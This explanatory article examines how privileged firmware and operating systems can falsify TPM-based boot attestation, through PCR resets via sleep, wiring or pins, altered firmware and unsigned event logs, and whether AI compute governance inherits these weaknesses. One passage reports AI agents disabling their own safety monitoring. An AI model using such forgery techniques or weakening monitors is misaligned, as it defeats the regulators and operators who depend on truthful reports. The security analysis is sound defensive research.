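# Can privileged software falsify hardware attestation, and does AI compute governance inherit the weakness?

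## What remote attestation reports, and who must be trusted

In remote attestation, a machine sends a distant party a signed report of the hardware and software it is running. Companies use it to keep tampered laptops off their networks, and cloud customers use it to check a rented server before sending it private data. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) traces the hardware behind it to the malware of the late 1990s, which had begun to infect start-up code that antivirus programs rarely checked. The paper concludes that software cannot effectively verify itself. Malware with the same privileges as an antivirus program can switch that program off, so the record of what a machine runs must be kept where ordinary software cannot rewrite it.

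Proposals for compute governance, which would oversee AI development through the chips it needs, put remote attestation to a harder use. If those chips could report what they had computed, a regulator or treaty partner could remotely check compliance with a limit on AI training. They would be checking the operator, meaning whoever owns or runs the machine. The operator picks the firmware, employs the administrators and may have good reason to want a false report.

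Cryptography protects a report fairly well once hardware has signed it. Any weakness lies earlier, in whatever supplies the facts that the hardware signs.

### Attester, verifier and reference values

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the source of the usual vocabulary. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, published it in 2023. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks this evidence against reference values, the values it expects to see. A software maker might supply these as a list of fingerprints of its approved releases. Often another party acts on the outcome, such as a bank that refuses to transact with a server in an unknown state.

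A match with a reference value shows only that the software on the machine is the software on the list. Somebody still has to decide whether that software belongs on the list. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge this when they say that attestation can find a system to be in a good state "for some value of 'good'".

The fingerprints are hashes. A hash function H turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same input always gives the same string, and nobody can feasibly find a different input that gives that string. In this field, a measurement is the hash of a piece of software or configuration, taken before the software runs.

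Only the holder of a secret key can produce digital signatures with it, but anyone with the matching public key can check them. In remote attestation, the secret key is called the attestation key and is stored inside the hardware. The manufacturer vouches for the key with a certificate, so a verifier who trusts the manufacturer can trust a machine it has never seen. This works only if the key stays secret, because anyone who copies it, in the factory or from the finished chip, can sign whatever they like.

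A report's signature stays valid indefinitely, so a machine could save a report made while it ran approved software and present it a year later. This is called a replay attack. To prevent it, the verifier first sends a nonce, an unpredictable random number, and the hardware includes it in what it signs. The verifier rejects an old report because it contains the wrong nonce.

The nonce shows only that the hardware signed after the verifier sent it. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the signed values may be much older, since a machine can take a measurement at start-up and store it until someone asks.

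### Measured boot and the extend rule

When a server starts, it first runs the motherboard's own code, called boot firmware (UEFI), which sets up the machine. The firmware loads a small program called a bootloader, which loads the kernel, the core of the operating system. Whoever takes over an early stage can control every stage after it, so a useful report has to cover the whole sequence.

Measured boot does this with a Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, a security chip or firmware component that stores measurements and signs them. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, maintains the specification, *TPM 2.0 Library*, which reached version 185 in March 2026. Before each boot stage hands over control, it computes the hash of the next stage, sends that hash to the TPM, and adds an entry to the event log, the host's list of measured items. The next stage then runs and does the same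 for its successor.

Nothing measures the first code that runs at boot, which is called the root of trust for measurement. Osborn and Challener want this code completely write-protected so that nobody can make it send the TPM the expected values instead of the true ones. They also distinguish measured boot from Secure Boot, in which the firmware checks the bootloader's signature before running it. Measured boot records measurements without blocking any code, and leaves it to someone else to act on the record.

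The TPM keeps that record in platform configuration registers, or PCRs. No command writes a chosen value into a PCR. Software can only extend it, and the TPM then computes

new PCR = H(old PCR || measurement)

where || means that the TPM joins the two strings end to end before hashing them. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of a widely used open-source firmware project, gives this as the only way to modify a PCR. (Resets are the exception: the PCRs for boot measurements return to a fixed starting value when the TPM starts afresh, and under the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft, software cannot reset them by command.)

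A small example shows what the rule achieves. Take a machine that measures three components, firmware, bootloader and kernel, with measurements f, b and k. Real machines spread these over several PCRs, but one will do here. Call its starting value P0. Then:

P1 = H(P0 || f)

P2 = H(P1 || b)

P3 = H(P2 || k)

If an intruder replaces the bootloader with one whose measurement is b\*, P1 stays the same because the firmware is unchanged. The next value becomes Q2 = H(P1 || b\*), which differs from P2. The final value becomes H(Q2 || k), which differs from P3 even though the kernel is unchanged. To reach P3 with one more extension, the false bootloader would need a string x for which H(Q2 || x) = P3, and a sound hash function makes finding such a string infeasible.

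Suppose instead that all three components are genuine but the last two arrive in the wrong order. The PCR then ends at H(H(P1 || k) || b), which differs from the H(H(P1 || b) || k) that the verifier expects. The final value thus depends on both the measurements and their order, and a later stage cannot erase or reorder what an earlier stage recorded.

All of this depends on the hash function. The older TPM 1.2 used SHA-1, which was designed so that finding two inputs with the same hash would take about 2^80 attempts. Osborn and Challener report that an attack found in 2005 cut this to 2^69, and that estimates had fallen to around 2^61.5 by the time they wrote. Someone who could find such a pair might prepare a harmless bootloader and a harmful one with the same measurement. The Trusted Computing Group draft requires support for the stronger SHA-256 and SHA-384, so one should look for the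 weakness somewhere other than the hash function.

The extend rule is deterministic, so anyone who sends f, b and k, in that order, to a newly reset PCR will end at P3. Verifiers need this property to work out P3 in advance. But it is also a weakness, because P3 proves only that the TPM received those three values, not which code ran.

These PCRs also don't cover everything a verifier might care about. TianoCore tells firmware developers to exclude anything that changes from one start to the next, such as the system clock, and anything unique to one machine, such as a serial number. Two identical servers with identical software should therefore show identical values. The values describe a type of machine at start-up and do not record what it computed afterwards.

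To get the PCR values out to a verifier, the TPM signs them in a statement called a quote. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe the exchange:

1. The verifier creates a nonce and sends it to the machine with a list of the PCRs it wants to see.
2. An agent, which is a program on that machine, passes the request to the TPM.
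3. The TPM signs the chosen PCR values and the nonce with its attestation key.
4. The agent collects the event log and the certificate for the attestation key, and sends them back with the quote.
5. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce. It then recomputes the PCR values from the log and compares each logged measurement with its reference value.

The log is included because a PCR value alone doesn't show which component changed. The agent in the middle can do only limited harm. It can refuse to answer, but if it alters a PCR value, the signature fails, and if it substitutes an old quote, the nonce is wrong.

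### Measuring, storing and signing

Measured boot involves three separate jobs: taking measurements, storing them where later software cannot rewrite them, and signing them. Much confusion about "hardware-backed" security comes from conflating these jobs. Bartock and colleagues treat the part that does each job as a root of trust because the layers above would not normally detect its misbehavior.

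On many machines, the TPM stores and signs measurements but does not take them. TianoCore assigns that job to the platform firmware, which is host code. According to Osborn and Challener, the designers wanted a part that would add a dollar or less to the price of a PC, so they chose a passive chip that responds only to commands from the platform's software. They did not build a device that inspects main memory itself, although that idea was already old.

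Birkholz and colleagues note in their definitions that a TPM does not collect claims, so the attester is the TPM together with whatever component supplies them. The TPM's signature does not show that the claims are true. Similarly, a notary's stamp can establish who signed a letter and when, but not whether its contents are true.

Some platforms move the first measurement into hardware. On servers with Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, the root of trust for measurement is the processor's microcode, the low-level code inside the chip. Intel's Boot Guard can have a separate Intel module measure the initial firmware before it runs. This is an improvement because the firmware cannot falsify its own measurement.

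It settles only the first link, however. The argument for the whole chain is like a proof by induction. The base case is that the first measurement is true, and the inductive step is that a genuine stage with no exploitable flaws will measure the next stage truthfully. If both hold, every measurement in the log is true. If the base case fails, a single false measurement at the start can make everything after it appear genuine. If the inductive step fails at some stage, for example because an approved bootloader has an exploitable bug, the measurements up to that bootloader are still reliable, but the later ones cannot be trusted. The verifier sees the same P3 in all of these cases, so it cannot use that value to tell them apart.

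### Privileged host software, and the attempt to exclude it

Privileged host software is code that controls the whole machine. It runs in layers beneath the applications. The operating system's kernel controls the applications and can read their memory. On a cloud server, the kernel often runs in a virtual machine under a hypervisor, the software that creates and runs virtual machines. The boot firmware runs before all of these and prepares the machine for them. A layer usually has no protection against the layers beneath it.

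A trusted computing base is everything that must behave correctly for a security claim to hold. When a quote supports the claim "this server runs kernel K", the trusted computing base includes the root of trust for measurement, every boot stage up to the kernel, the TPM and the TPM's manufacturer. A claim about an application also requires trusting the kernel and any hypervisor. This is a lot of code, and the operator can replace most of it.

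A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor feature meant to reduce the number of parties that must be trusted by isolating a program or a whole virtual machine from the rest of the host. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes how an encryption engine encrypts data before it goes into memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. A hypervisor that reads the memory finds ciphertext. The aim is to protect code and data even when someone has compromised the operating system. A virtual machine that a TEE protects from its own hypervisor is called a confidential virtual machine.

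The change matters for attestation because the processor and its firmware now do the measuring. They hash the virtual machine's initial contents and sign the result, called the launch measurement, in an attestation report. In principle, hardware now does all three jobs and the host is no longer part of the trusted computing base, although researchers have found ways for a host to forge such reports.

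Even in theory, the host still controls when the virtual machine runs and supplies its storage and network connection. Birkholz and colleagues observe that in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected environment, so software inside has no trustworthy way to tell the time.

### Three adversaries

How much all this matters depends on who wants the false report.

The TPM's designers had in mind an outsider who has broken into a company's server. The intruder may well gain control of the kernel, but has to work over a network, without physical access to the machine. The company bought the machine, chose its firmware and wants to know its true state. If the intruder replaces the bootloader to survive a restart, genuine firmware will measure the replacement and the next quote will reveal it. An AI agent with administrator rights would have much the same reach without having to break in.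 This is a practical concern, since ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) relays the company's October account of two cases in which its agents weakened internal safety monitoring.

A cloud provider that wants to spy on a customer has much more access to the machine. It runs the hypervisor, installs the firmware and controls entry to the building. But the customer acts as the verifier, sends no data until the report has passed, and chooses the software inside the confidential virtual machine. The boundary of a confidential virtual machine suits this case because it separates software the customer trusts from a host the customer does not.

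An operator hiding its own computing from a regulator has every power of the cloud provider, and the boundary between guest and host no longer helps in the same way because both belong to the operator. The regulator has no secret of its own to withhold until the report checks out. With an ordinary TPM, the operator may be choosing the code that takes the first measurement, and it can spend months preparing and buy spare machines to practise on. No manufacturer publishes approved hashes for a laboratory's private training code, so somebody would have to review that code before its hashes could serve as reference values. The operator also may not need to falsify anything, because a true report about one virtual machine does not show what else the same server is doing, or what is happening on a server the regulator has never heard of.

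Some devices already have to keep secrets from their owners. Birkholz and colleagues mention mobile phones and the small devices people use to log in to websites, where the owner must not be able to extract the keys. They also describe a manufacturer that ships a machine-learning model inside its products and wants to hide it from customers. So securing a device against its owner is not hopeless in principle. But they warn that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, and that a verifier may trust a device on its own premises while distrusting devices that others own. The highest grade of protection they describe requires specialised hardware that resists people who open the chip or disturb its power supply. A defence that stops a phone's owner may not stop a data-centre operator with an engineering department.

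The operator does not start with the attestation key, which the manufacturer put in the hardware. To deceive the verifier, the operator must extract that key, get genuine hardware to sign something false, or keep an unfavorable fact out of the report. A useful test of any attestation scheme is therefore to ask, for each reported fact, who produces it, who signs it, and who could change or withhold it in between. For an ordinary measured boot, the answers are as follows.

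| Reported fact | Who produces it | Who signs it | Who could change or withhold it in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the first firmware | The firmware itself, or the processor on some platforms | The TPM | Where the firmware measures itself, anyone able to rewrite it |
| Measurement of the kernel | The bootloader | The TPM | Any boot stage that ran earlier |
| PCR values at the time of the quote | The TPM, from what the host sent it | The TPM | The host can withhold the quote but cannot alter it |
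| Event log | Each boot stage in turn | Nobody; the verifier checks it against the quote | The host, which stores it |
| Freshness of the quote | The verifier, through its nonce | The TPM | The host can hold the nonce back, and then has no valid quote to send |

Withholding a report is a bigger problem when enforcing a limit on AI training than in the standard uses of attestation, where the attester loses access by doing so. Birkholz and colleagues have the party that relies on attestation assume non-compliance until it receives a good result. This works for a bank, which can refuse to connect to a device that sends no report. But an operator under a training limit may not want a connection to anything, and its chips keep computing whether or not it sends a report. The regulator therefore needs another consequence for withholding, such as an inspection.

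## How firmware and operating systems forge boot measurements

A verifier can infer from P3, the final PCR value in the example above, that a machine booted genuine software only by making assumptions about how that value was produced. *A Bad Dream* (Han, Shin and colleagues, 2018) lists three conditions, taken from earlier work by the security researcher Bernhard Kauer: the first measuring code must be trustworthy, only trusted code may reset the PCRs, and the chain of measurements must have no gaps. These conditions depend on the motherboard and its firmware, not on cryptography, and researchers have found machines on which software could break them.

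### Firmware that misreports itself

On many machines, the root of trust for measurement has been ordinary firmware in a flash chip that software can rewrite. *BIOS Chronomancy*, a 2013 paper from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, describes an attack on this firmware in a Dell Latitude E6400 laptop (BIOS is the older name for boot firmware). Butterworth, Kallenberg and colleagues changed only 51 bytes of the laptop's measuring code, and the altered firmware then sent the TPM the measurement of a clean BIOS.

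In the notation of the example, the firmware's true measurement is now a different value, f\*, but the TPM receives f. It computes H(P0 || f) = P1, just as on an untouched machine. If the bootloader and kernel are genuine, the PCR ends at P3 and the quote passes every check the verifier makes. These checks cover only what happened after the TPM received f, so they can't detect that f is not the firmware's true measurement. The quote is authentic, because a genuine TPM correctly signed its own PCR values, but the verifier still reaches a false conclusion about the firmware.

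Butterworth and colleagues tested one laptop, but they considered the attack broadly applicable because every root of trust for measurement they had seen was in rewritable firmware. They also wrote a second piece of malware that survived attempts to overwrite the infected firmware with a clean copy. An owner who suspects an infection therefore can't trust the next quote just because they reinstalled the firmware.

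The attacker must be able to rewrite the firmware. Han and colleagues report that the MITRE team did this by exploiting a flawed update process. An intruder therefore needs both control of the operating system and such a flaw. An operator needs neither, because they can rewrite the chip directly.

As a remedy, Butterworth and colleagues at MITRE timed the firmware while it checked itself. In timing-based attestation, a routine computes a checksum over its own code, starting from an unpredictable number so an attacker can't prepare the answer in advance. Its programmers make it as fast as the processor allows. Altered code can return the right checksum only by doing extra work, such as looking up the original bytes, which takes longer. The TPM keeps the time, so the host can't falsify it. The MITRE team moved an existing version of this check from the Windows kernel into a manufacturer's real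 firmware, where it detected both of their pieces of malware.

This method works much better against malware that the machine's owner wants to find than against the owner. The verifier has to know how long unmodified code takes to run on that exact hardware, and an operator could install a faster processor or have a second computer work out the answer. Passing the check also shows only that the code was intact while the check ran. The industry has mostly relied instead on having the processor check the firmware before running it.

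### Why a replayed sequence looks like a real boot

If the firmware and bootloader measure correctly but the operator boots a modified kernel, the PCR records the change, and the kernel can't get the PCR back to P3 by extending it further.

If the PCR is reset to P0 while the modified kernel is still running, however, the kernel can send f, b and k to the TPM itself. It can find these values in the event log of a normal boot, where the firmware recorded them for the verifier. The PCR then passes through P1 and P2 to the same P3 as in a real boot, so no analysis of the PCR values could tell the two histories apart. A TPM 2.0 quote includes a count of resets, but a genuine restart also raises that count, so the count can show that the TPM restarted but not whether the rest of the machine did.

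As protection, the designers made the TPM reset only when the whole machine resets. That reset would stop the modified kernel, and the firmware would take the first measurement again. Each of the following attacks resets the TPM without resetting the whole machine.

### Resets through sleep

When a PC goes to sleep it may cut the power to its TPM, which would then lose its PCR values. Under the specification, the operating system therefore commands the TPM to save its state before sleep, and the firmware commands it to restore that state on waking. Han and colleagues, at South Korea's National Security Research Institute, studied what happens when a compromised operating system doesn't send the save command.

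A TPM 1.2 that wakes with no saved state to restore enters failure mode and stays unusable until the machine restarts. A TPM 2.0 only returned an error and waited for further commands. Under its specification, the firmware was expected to take "corrective action", but this was neither required nor explained. As a result, some machines woke with empty PCRs that a compromised kernel could fill.

Han and colleagues tested 11 configurations. All six with a TPM 2.0, from Intel, Dell, Gigabyte and ASUS, let software reset the PCRs. None of the five with a TPM 1.2 did. Four of those went into failure mode, and one, a Dell, kept its old PCR values. On one Gigabyte machine the reset worked but the replay failed by accident, because the firmware had logged measurements that it never sent to the TPM.

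The most telling case is a Dell Optiplex 7040, which was vulnerable with the newer kind of TPM but safe with the older one, even though the firmware version was the same. This supports the researchers' diagnosis that the fault lay in the specification, as does the fact that four manufacturers made the same mistake. The flaw is publicly catalogued as CVE-2018-6622.

The attack required control of the kernel but not altered firmware or physical access, both of which Han and colleagues excluded from their assumptions. Intel and Dell were preparing firmware patches when the paper appeared. Han and colleagues also wanted the specification to require TPM 2.0 devices to enter failure mode, and suggested disabling the sleep state in the meantime. They tested desktops, small PCs, laptops and a workstation, so the results do not show how many rack servers had the flaw.

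### Resets through the motherboard's wiring

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard. It detects a restart from an electrical signal and cannot check whether the machine actually restarted.

On a few Chromebooks, software could produce this signal. According to The Chromium Projects' *Privilege escalation via unchecked TPM reset*, an attacker with root privileges (full administrator rights) could use the power-management circuitry to reset the TPM while the main processor kept running. The notice says that remote attestation of the boot mode was no longer trustworthy on these models, even though the flaw did not expose the secrets inside the TPM, which include the attestation key.

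Google released a firmware update that blocked the operating system's access to the circuitry, and it changed the wiring in new devices. The update included a version number that prevented a return to the old firmware. This fix worked because one company controlled the firmware of all the affected models and was not itself trying to hide anything.

The firmware developer Mate Kukri found a more general version of the problem, described in *TPM GPIO fail* (2024). On Intel platforms with a discrete TPM, the chipset sends the TPM's reset signal through a pin that can serve several purposes. If the boot firmware has not locked the pin's settings, an attacker who controls the operating system can reconfigure the pin and use it to reset the TPM, without physical access to the machine.

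The firmware can prevent this by locking the pin before it hands over control. Intel told Kukri that its confidential guide for firmware writers explains when to do so, and that its own products were therefore not directly affected. It assigned no CVE number. Kukri reported that he had not yet found a device on the market that applied the lock correctly. Coreboot, an open-source firmware project, does contain locking code, but an analysis in its bug tracker concluded that one of its two methods did nothing because essentially no platform had implemented it, and that the other probably failed on every Intel generation before Alder Lake. Kukri didn't survey the market systematically, so some devices may lock the pin correctly, but his failure to find one suggests that a verifier shouldn't assume that a given device does.

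Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, achieved the same result by interfering with the TPM's electrical connections to reset it. They did this to the discrete TPM 2.0 in a Lenovo laptop and in a current desktop motherboard, about 18 years after Kauer had reset an older TPM the same way. The attack took about ten minutes and needed physical access to the machine. They wanted to unlock an encrypted disk, and the TPM released the key because its PCRs had reached the expected values, which a remote verifier also relies on.

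Several of the defences they assess can work against a laptop thief but not against a dishonest operator. They rate a PIN as strong protection, but an operator knows its own PIN. Hiding the PCR values would also work, but attestation requires revealing them. They consider encrypting the connection between the processor and the TPM ineffective, because the attacker needs only a reset and the event log. Of their strong countermeasures, only putting the TPM inside the processor remains.

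### Verified firmware, and who holds the key

Intel's Boot Guard is the direct answer to firmware that lies about itself. 9elements' *Hardware assisted root of trust mechanism and coreboot internals* (2021), an account by a firmware company that set it up on a server, explains how it works:

1. Before any of the motherboard's firmware runs, the processor runs a module that Intel has signed.
2. The module compares a public key with a hash that someone has burned permanently into fuses in the hardware.
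3. That key vouches for a second key, whose holder has signed the expected hash of the initial boot block, the first part of the firmware.
4. The module hashes the initial boot block and compares the result. Depending on its settings, it then halts the machine or reports an error and lets it start.

With the strict setting, the 51-byte change to the Dell's measuring code would have altered the hash, and the laptop would not have started. But Boot Guard checks only the initial boot block, which must then check the rest of the firmware. The protection also depends on the signed firmware having no exploitable flaws. The Trusted Computing Group's *TPM Active Interposer Mitigation Guidance for Data Centers* (2026), a draft for public comment, warns that genuine, signed firmware can contain bugs even with Boot Guard or its AMD counterpart switched on.

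Boot Guard can also measure the firmware without blocking anything, but Kukri showed that this is not sufficient for attestation on a machine with a discrete TPM. Intel's module reports the true value f\* before the altered firmware runs. The firmware can then reset the TPM, which erases the true measurement, and send f instead. Locking the pin doesn't help, because the firmware sets the lock.

Kukri suggested that Intel have one of its own components lock the pin before the firmware starts. Intel declined, replying that "the Measured Boot mode attack is not a concern". It reasoned that the attacker would need physical access, and that anyone with such access can already put a device between the processor and a discrete TPM and control what the TPM records. Kukri agreed that this holds for a thief who wants to decrypt a disk once, but objected that an attacker who alters a laptop's firmware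 and returns the laptop to its owner leaves far less trace than one who installs extra hardware. For compute governance, Intel's reply matters more than the flaw, because it effectively concedes that a discrete TPM gives little protection against anyone with physical access to the machine, which the operator always has.

Under the strict setting, protection also depends on whose key the fuses hold. In the arrangement 9elements describes, the key belongs to the hardware owner, who can authorise several manufacturers to supply firmware over the machine's life. IBM's *Ownership and control of firmware in Open Compute Project devices* describes a more usual arrangement, in which the server's manufacturer controls the firmware keys and the initial configuration determines whether someone else may take them over. Both arrangements keep out intruders, but only the second restrains the operator,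 and only if the manufacturer refuses to sign whatever a large customer asks for. An operator that holds the key can sign firmware that reports false measurements, and Boot Guard will accept the signature.

### Starting the chain after boot

A dynamic root of trust for measurement is designed to avoid depending on all the code that runs during start-up. After boot, a special processor instruction begins a new chain of measurements. On Intel machines with Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), a module signed by Intel measures a small piece of launch code, which then measures the kernel or hypervisor. AMD has its own version.

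The new chain has its own PCRs, which resist a simple reset and replay. An ordinary TPM reset leaves them at a value that no valid chain starts from. Only the processor's launch sequence sets them to the right starting value, and ordinary software can't imitate that sequence. A verifier that requires evidence of a dynamic launch therefore gains protection against an attack like Kukri's.

Han and colleagues found a way to forge measurements through tboot, the most widely used open-source launch code for TXT. The Intel module measured tboot's instructions and constants but not its changeable data, some of which determined which routines tboot used to communicate with the TPM. An attacker with control of the kernel could change that data before the machine slept. When the machine woke, tboot's own measurement still matched the genuine one, but tboot then ran the attacker's routines, which sent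 the TPM good measurements in place of the true ones.

The researchers forged the dynamic PCRs on four configurations, two with each generation of TPM. Many of their other machines lacked TXT or couldn't run tboot. The TPM version made no difference because the flaw was in software that every machine shared. The flaw is listed as CVE-2017-16837, and the researchers fixed it with a patch that removed the exposed data. The static chain was much harder to fix because each model needed new firmware.

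A larger limit is that a dynamic launch still depends partly on the firmware. Han and colleagues describe an earlier attack on TXT by Rafal Wojtczuk and Joanna Rutkowska, which used system management mode. Firmware sets up this processor mode, which has more privilege than a hypervisor, and the dynamic chain did not measure the code that runs in it. Wojtczuk and Rutkowska later exploited a bug in Intel's signed module to forge the PCR values. Intel (2026) now says TXT relies on Boot Guard to ensure that the firmware that configures the machine is valid. So if the operator controls the firmware, the dynamic root still has part of the problem it was meant to solve.

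### TPMs inside the processor

Some TPMs are part of the processor package rather than separate chips. *TPMScan* (2024) distinguishes firmware TPMs, which are programs that usually run on a separate core within the processor, from integrated TPMs, which are dedicated hardware in the processor's package. Neither has an external reset pin that the host could take over or someone could reach with a wire, so Werling and colleagues recommend them for new designs.

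They don't prevent false measurements, though. A TPM inside the processor still records whatever the host sends it, so firmware like MITRE's altered BIOS would forge measurements just as easily. The sleep flaw also came from the specification's instructions for TPMs and firmware, so moving the TPM would not by itself fix it.

These TPMs can also be attacked. TechSpot's *Researchers fully compromise AMD fTPM, confirming voltage fault injection vulnerability* reports that researchers extracted the secrets of AMD firmware TPMs by disturbing the processor's voltage, which requires physical access. A software attack appeared in August 2026. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a flaw that could let a privileged local attacker obtain a certificate for a false attestation key. This would be worse than a replay, because the attacker could then sign any PCR values.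 The flaw came from reference code that the Trusted Computing Group publishes for TPM makers, so it could affect any TPM built on that code, wherever the TPM is located. AMD has issued firmware updates.

### What an operator can leave off a current server

Most large servers lack the protection of a TPM inside the processor. The Trusted Computing Group wrote its 2026 draft for data centres because discrete TPMs typically hold the boot measurements there. AMD's bulletin lists firmware TPMs in only the small 4004 and 4005 series and some embedded models of its EPYC server processors, which is weak evidence that the larger ones lack them.

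Current servers support processor-verified firmware, but whoever builds or buys the server decides whether to use it. According to Intel's 2026 datasheet, manufacturers choose whether to enable Boot Guard, TXT or both. The datasheet covers a consumer chip, but consumer and server platforms share the design. 9elements note that companies with very large data centres often prefer the setting that reports an error and keeps booting, so that administrators can diagnose the fault.

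AMD's Platform Secure Boot also depends on fuses. ServeTheHome's *Lenovo is Using AMD PSB to Vendor Lock AMD CPUs* confirmed that Lenovo enables it on EPYC systems, which ties the processors to Lenovo's boards. The Trusted Computing Group lists this as a drawback because burned fuses limit how an owner can reuse the hardware, which is an ordinary commercial reason to leave the feature off. Okupski (2024), in *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot*, found that several major vendors had failed to configure it properly.

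The boot firmware locks the pins, but only if its developer included that step. On at least one modern server board, someone other than the manufacturer can write that firmware. Dasharo's *AMD platform security features* documents replacement open-source firmware for a Gigabyte board that takes AMD's recent Genoa and Turin server processors. This firmware protects the flash chip against unauthorised writing and locks the pins. An operator able to install it could also install a version that does neither.

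So an operator can leave out verified firmware and pin locking if it holds the signing key or buys boards with unburned fuses, and a quote will not reliably reveal the omission. Boot Guard can record its settings in the PCRs, but if Boot Guard is off, the operator's firmware is the first code to send anything to the TPM and can send the record that a machine with Boot Guard on would produce. Similarly, the evidence that a machine runs pin-locking firmware is the firmware's measurement, which software can replace if the pin is unlocked.

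A dynamic launch is one exception, because its PCRs show when no launch has taken place. The other is a machine whose fuses enforce a key that the operator doesn't control. The operator could not undo that in software, so a regulator could require such machines and check the fuse settings with the manufacturer or by inspection.

The Trusted Computing Group draft describes a sturdier design, which assumes a root of trust inside the processor's package that measures the firmware before it runs. The draft prefers that the verifier take as many measurements as possible from this root of trust instead of the TPM, so that a TPM reset would not affect them. For measurements that must still go to the TPM, the draft adds a checkpoint. Early firmware creates a record using a key that later software can't use, and the TPM erases the record whenever it resets. If the record is missing, the verifier can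 detect that the TPM has been reset since boot. The draft does not cover undiscovered bugs in genuine firmware or theft of the processor's root secret, and it warns against designing products from it yet. With such hardware, an operator could still run its own firmware, but the report would contain the true value f\*.

The verifier would then have to know what f\* means. *Why Nobody Can Verify What Booted Your Server*, an April 2026 essay by an engineer who has deployed measured boot, points out that no public database of known-good measurements exists. Some of Boot Guard's measurements use methods that Intel discloses only under confidentiality agreements, so an outsider can't recompute them. The number of valid combinations also grows quickly. Three firmware versions, two bootloaders, four kernels and three start-up disk images give 72 combinations for one server model and 360 for five.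 In practice, organisations record the measurements of machines they believe to be clean and use those as reference values. A regulator that did this on an operator's servers would take its reference values from the party it was meant to check.

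## What event logs prove, and what the host can leave out

Even with trustworthy reference values, a verifier needs the event log to learn which software a PCR value represents, and the host keeps that log unsigned. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* quotes the usual view that such logs are "not trusted on their own" and that the PCRs validate them.

### Replaying a log against a quote

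After checking the quote's signature, the verifier replays the log. According to *Go Event Log* (2024), the documentation of a software library for verifiers, the verifier starts with simulated PCRs, extends them with each logged measurement in order, and compares the results with the signed values. It extracts facts from the entries, such as whether Secure Boot was on, only after this comparison.

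In the three-component example, the log lists f, b and k, and the replay ends at P3. If the host deletes b from the log, the replay ends at H(P1 || k) instead, which doesn't match the quote.

Replaying the log is worthless if the verifier hasn't checked the quote properly. The Go Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Report* (2022) describes such a flaw in a Google library for attestation. The library could accept a quote that covered only some of the PCRs, or none, and then replay the log against PCR values that the quote had not authenticated. An attacker on the machine could therefore get a forged log accepted. Google fixed this in version 0.4.0. Corgea's *Go-Attestation*, a copy of a later security advisory, reports that the same library misread part of one kind of log entry, so a crafted log could add the attacker's own hashes to the verifier's trusted list. The code that reads logs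 is therefore part of the trusted computing base, and its input comes from the machine being checked.

When everything works, a match shows that the TPM received these measurements in this order, but not that the text beside each measurement is true. Google's *attest* documentation (2023) warns that an entry's type is "not verified by event log replays". For some entries, such as those recording Secure Boot settings, the log contains the measured data, so the verifier can hash it and compare the result with the measurement. For a firmware image, the log contains only a hash and a label. If an entry labelled as the approved kernel contained the hash of a different kernel, the log would still replay correctly, so the verifier must look up the hash and ignore the label.

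Google considers it much safer to rely on the raw PCR values and keep the log for debugging. This is sound advice for a few identical machines, but it is hard to follow across a varied fleet because there are so many valid combinations of PCR values.

Replay does not cover some log entries. *Understanding the Trusted Boot Chain Implementation* (Yao and Zimmer, 2020) describes informational entries that firmware writes to the log without extending any PCR, so the host can change them without causing a mismatch. One of these entries identifies the manufacturer's list of reference values for the machine.

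A match also does not show that the firmware measured everything it should have. Yao and Zimmer leave several measurements to each manufacturer, including most firmware settings, and the open-source project they describe contains no example of measuring updates to the processor's microcode. If a manufacturer omits one of these measurements, the log is shorter but still matches when replayed. *BootKeeper* (2019) looks for such gaps by checking whether the code in the firmware image measures what it might run. This analysis can report a gap where none exists, and it can miss one when the path through the code depends on information from outside the program.

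### A genuine machine whose log failed

Replay can also fail on a machine that nobody has tampered with. *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log* (Matthew Garrett, 2023) describes a computer whose log did not match the PCR for the Secure Boot policy. Some versions of Boot Guard measure their own settings into this PCR before the firmware starts. No log exists at that point, so the firmware has to recalculate the measurement later and write the entry. On this machine the firmware miscalculated it, so the log contained a different value from the one the TPM had received.

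One wrong log entry makes every entry for the same PCR useless, because the verifier can't tell which is wrong. Garrett could not determine from the log whether Secure Boot had been on. He recorded the signals between the processor and the TPM during start-up, found the value Boot Guard had actually sent, and put it in the log, which then replayed correctly. He found no public documentation on calculating the value, so the easiest fix was to hard-code the correction.

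A strict verifier would have rejected this machine even though its security was intact. A lenient verifier needs an exception for every faulty firmware version, and somebody has to diagnose each fault first. Garrett could diagnose this fault because he had the board in front of him. A regulator checking thousands of remote servers would see only the mismatch, and an operator who had altered a log could blame a firmware bug. The regulator would probably do better to require server models whose logs are known to replay correctly, and to treat every mismatch as a failure until someone has explained it.

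Garrett also describes a safeguard that limits how far firmware can imitate Boot Guard. Boot Guard takes its first measurement at a TPM privilege level that only the processor can use, which gives the firmware's PCR a different starting value. If Boot Guard is off, the operator's firmware can't reproduce that value by itself. If a verifier finds that the PCR started from that value, this is some evidence that Boot Guard took the first measurement, as long as nobody has reset the TPM since then or wired a device between it and the processor.

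### Measurement after boot

The boot log ends soon after the kernel takes over, while a training run may continue for months. The Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) continues the record by hashing files as programs open or run them, adding each hash to a log and extending a PCR. A policy determines which files it measures. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA Event Log*, a boot log may hold 50 entries, while a reasonable IMA policy produces about 5,000 at start-up and the IMA log can grow to 100,000.

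The kernel may add entries while the attestation software is collecting the log, so the verifier can't require the whole log to match the quote. Because the kernel writes each entry before it extends the PCR, an unaltered log contains every entry the quote covers and may contain later ones. The verifier replays entries until the result matches the signed value and discards the rest.

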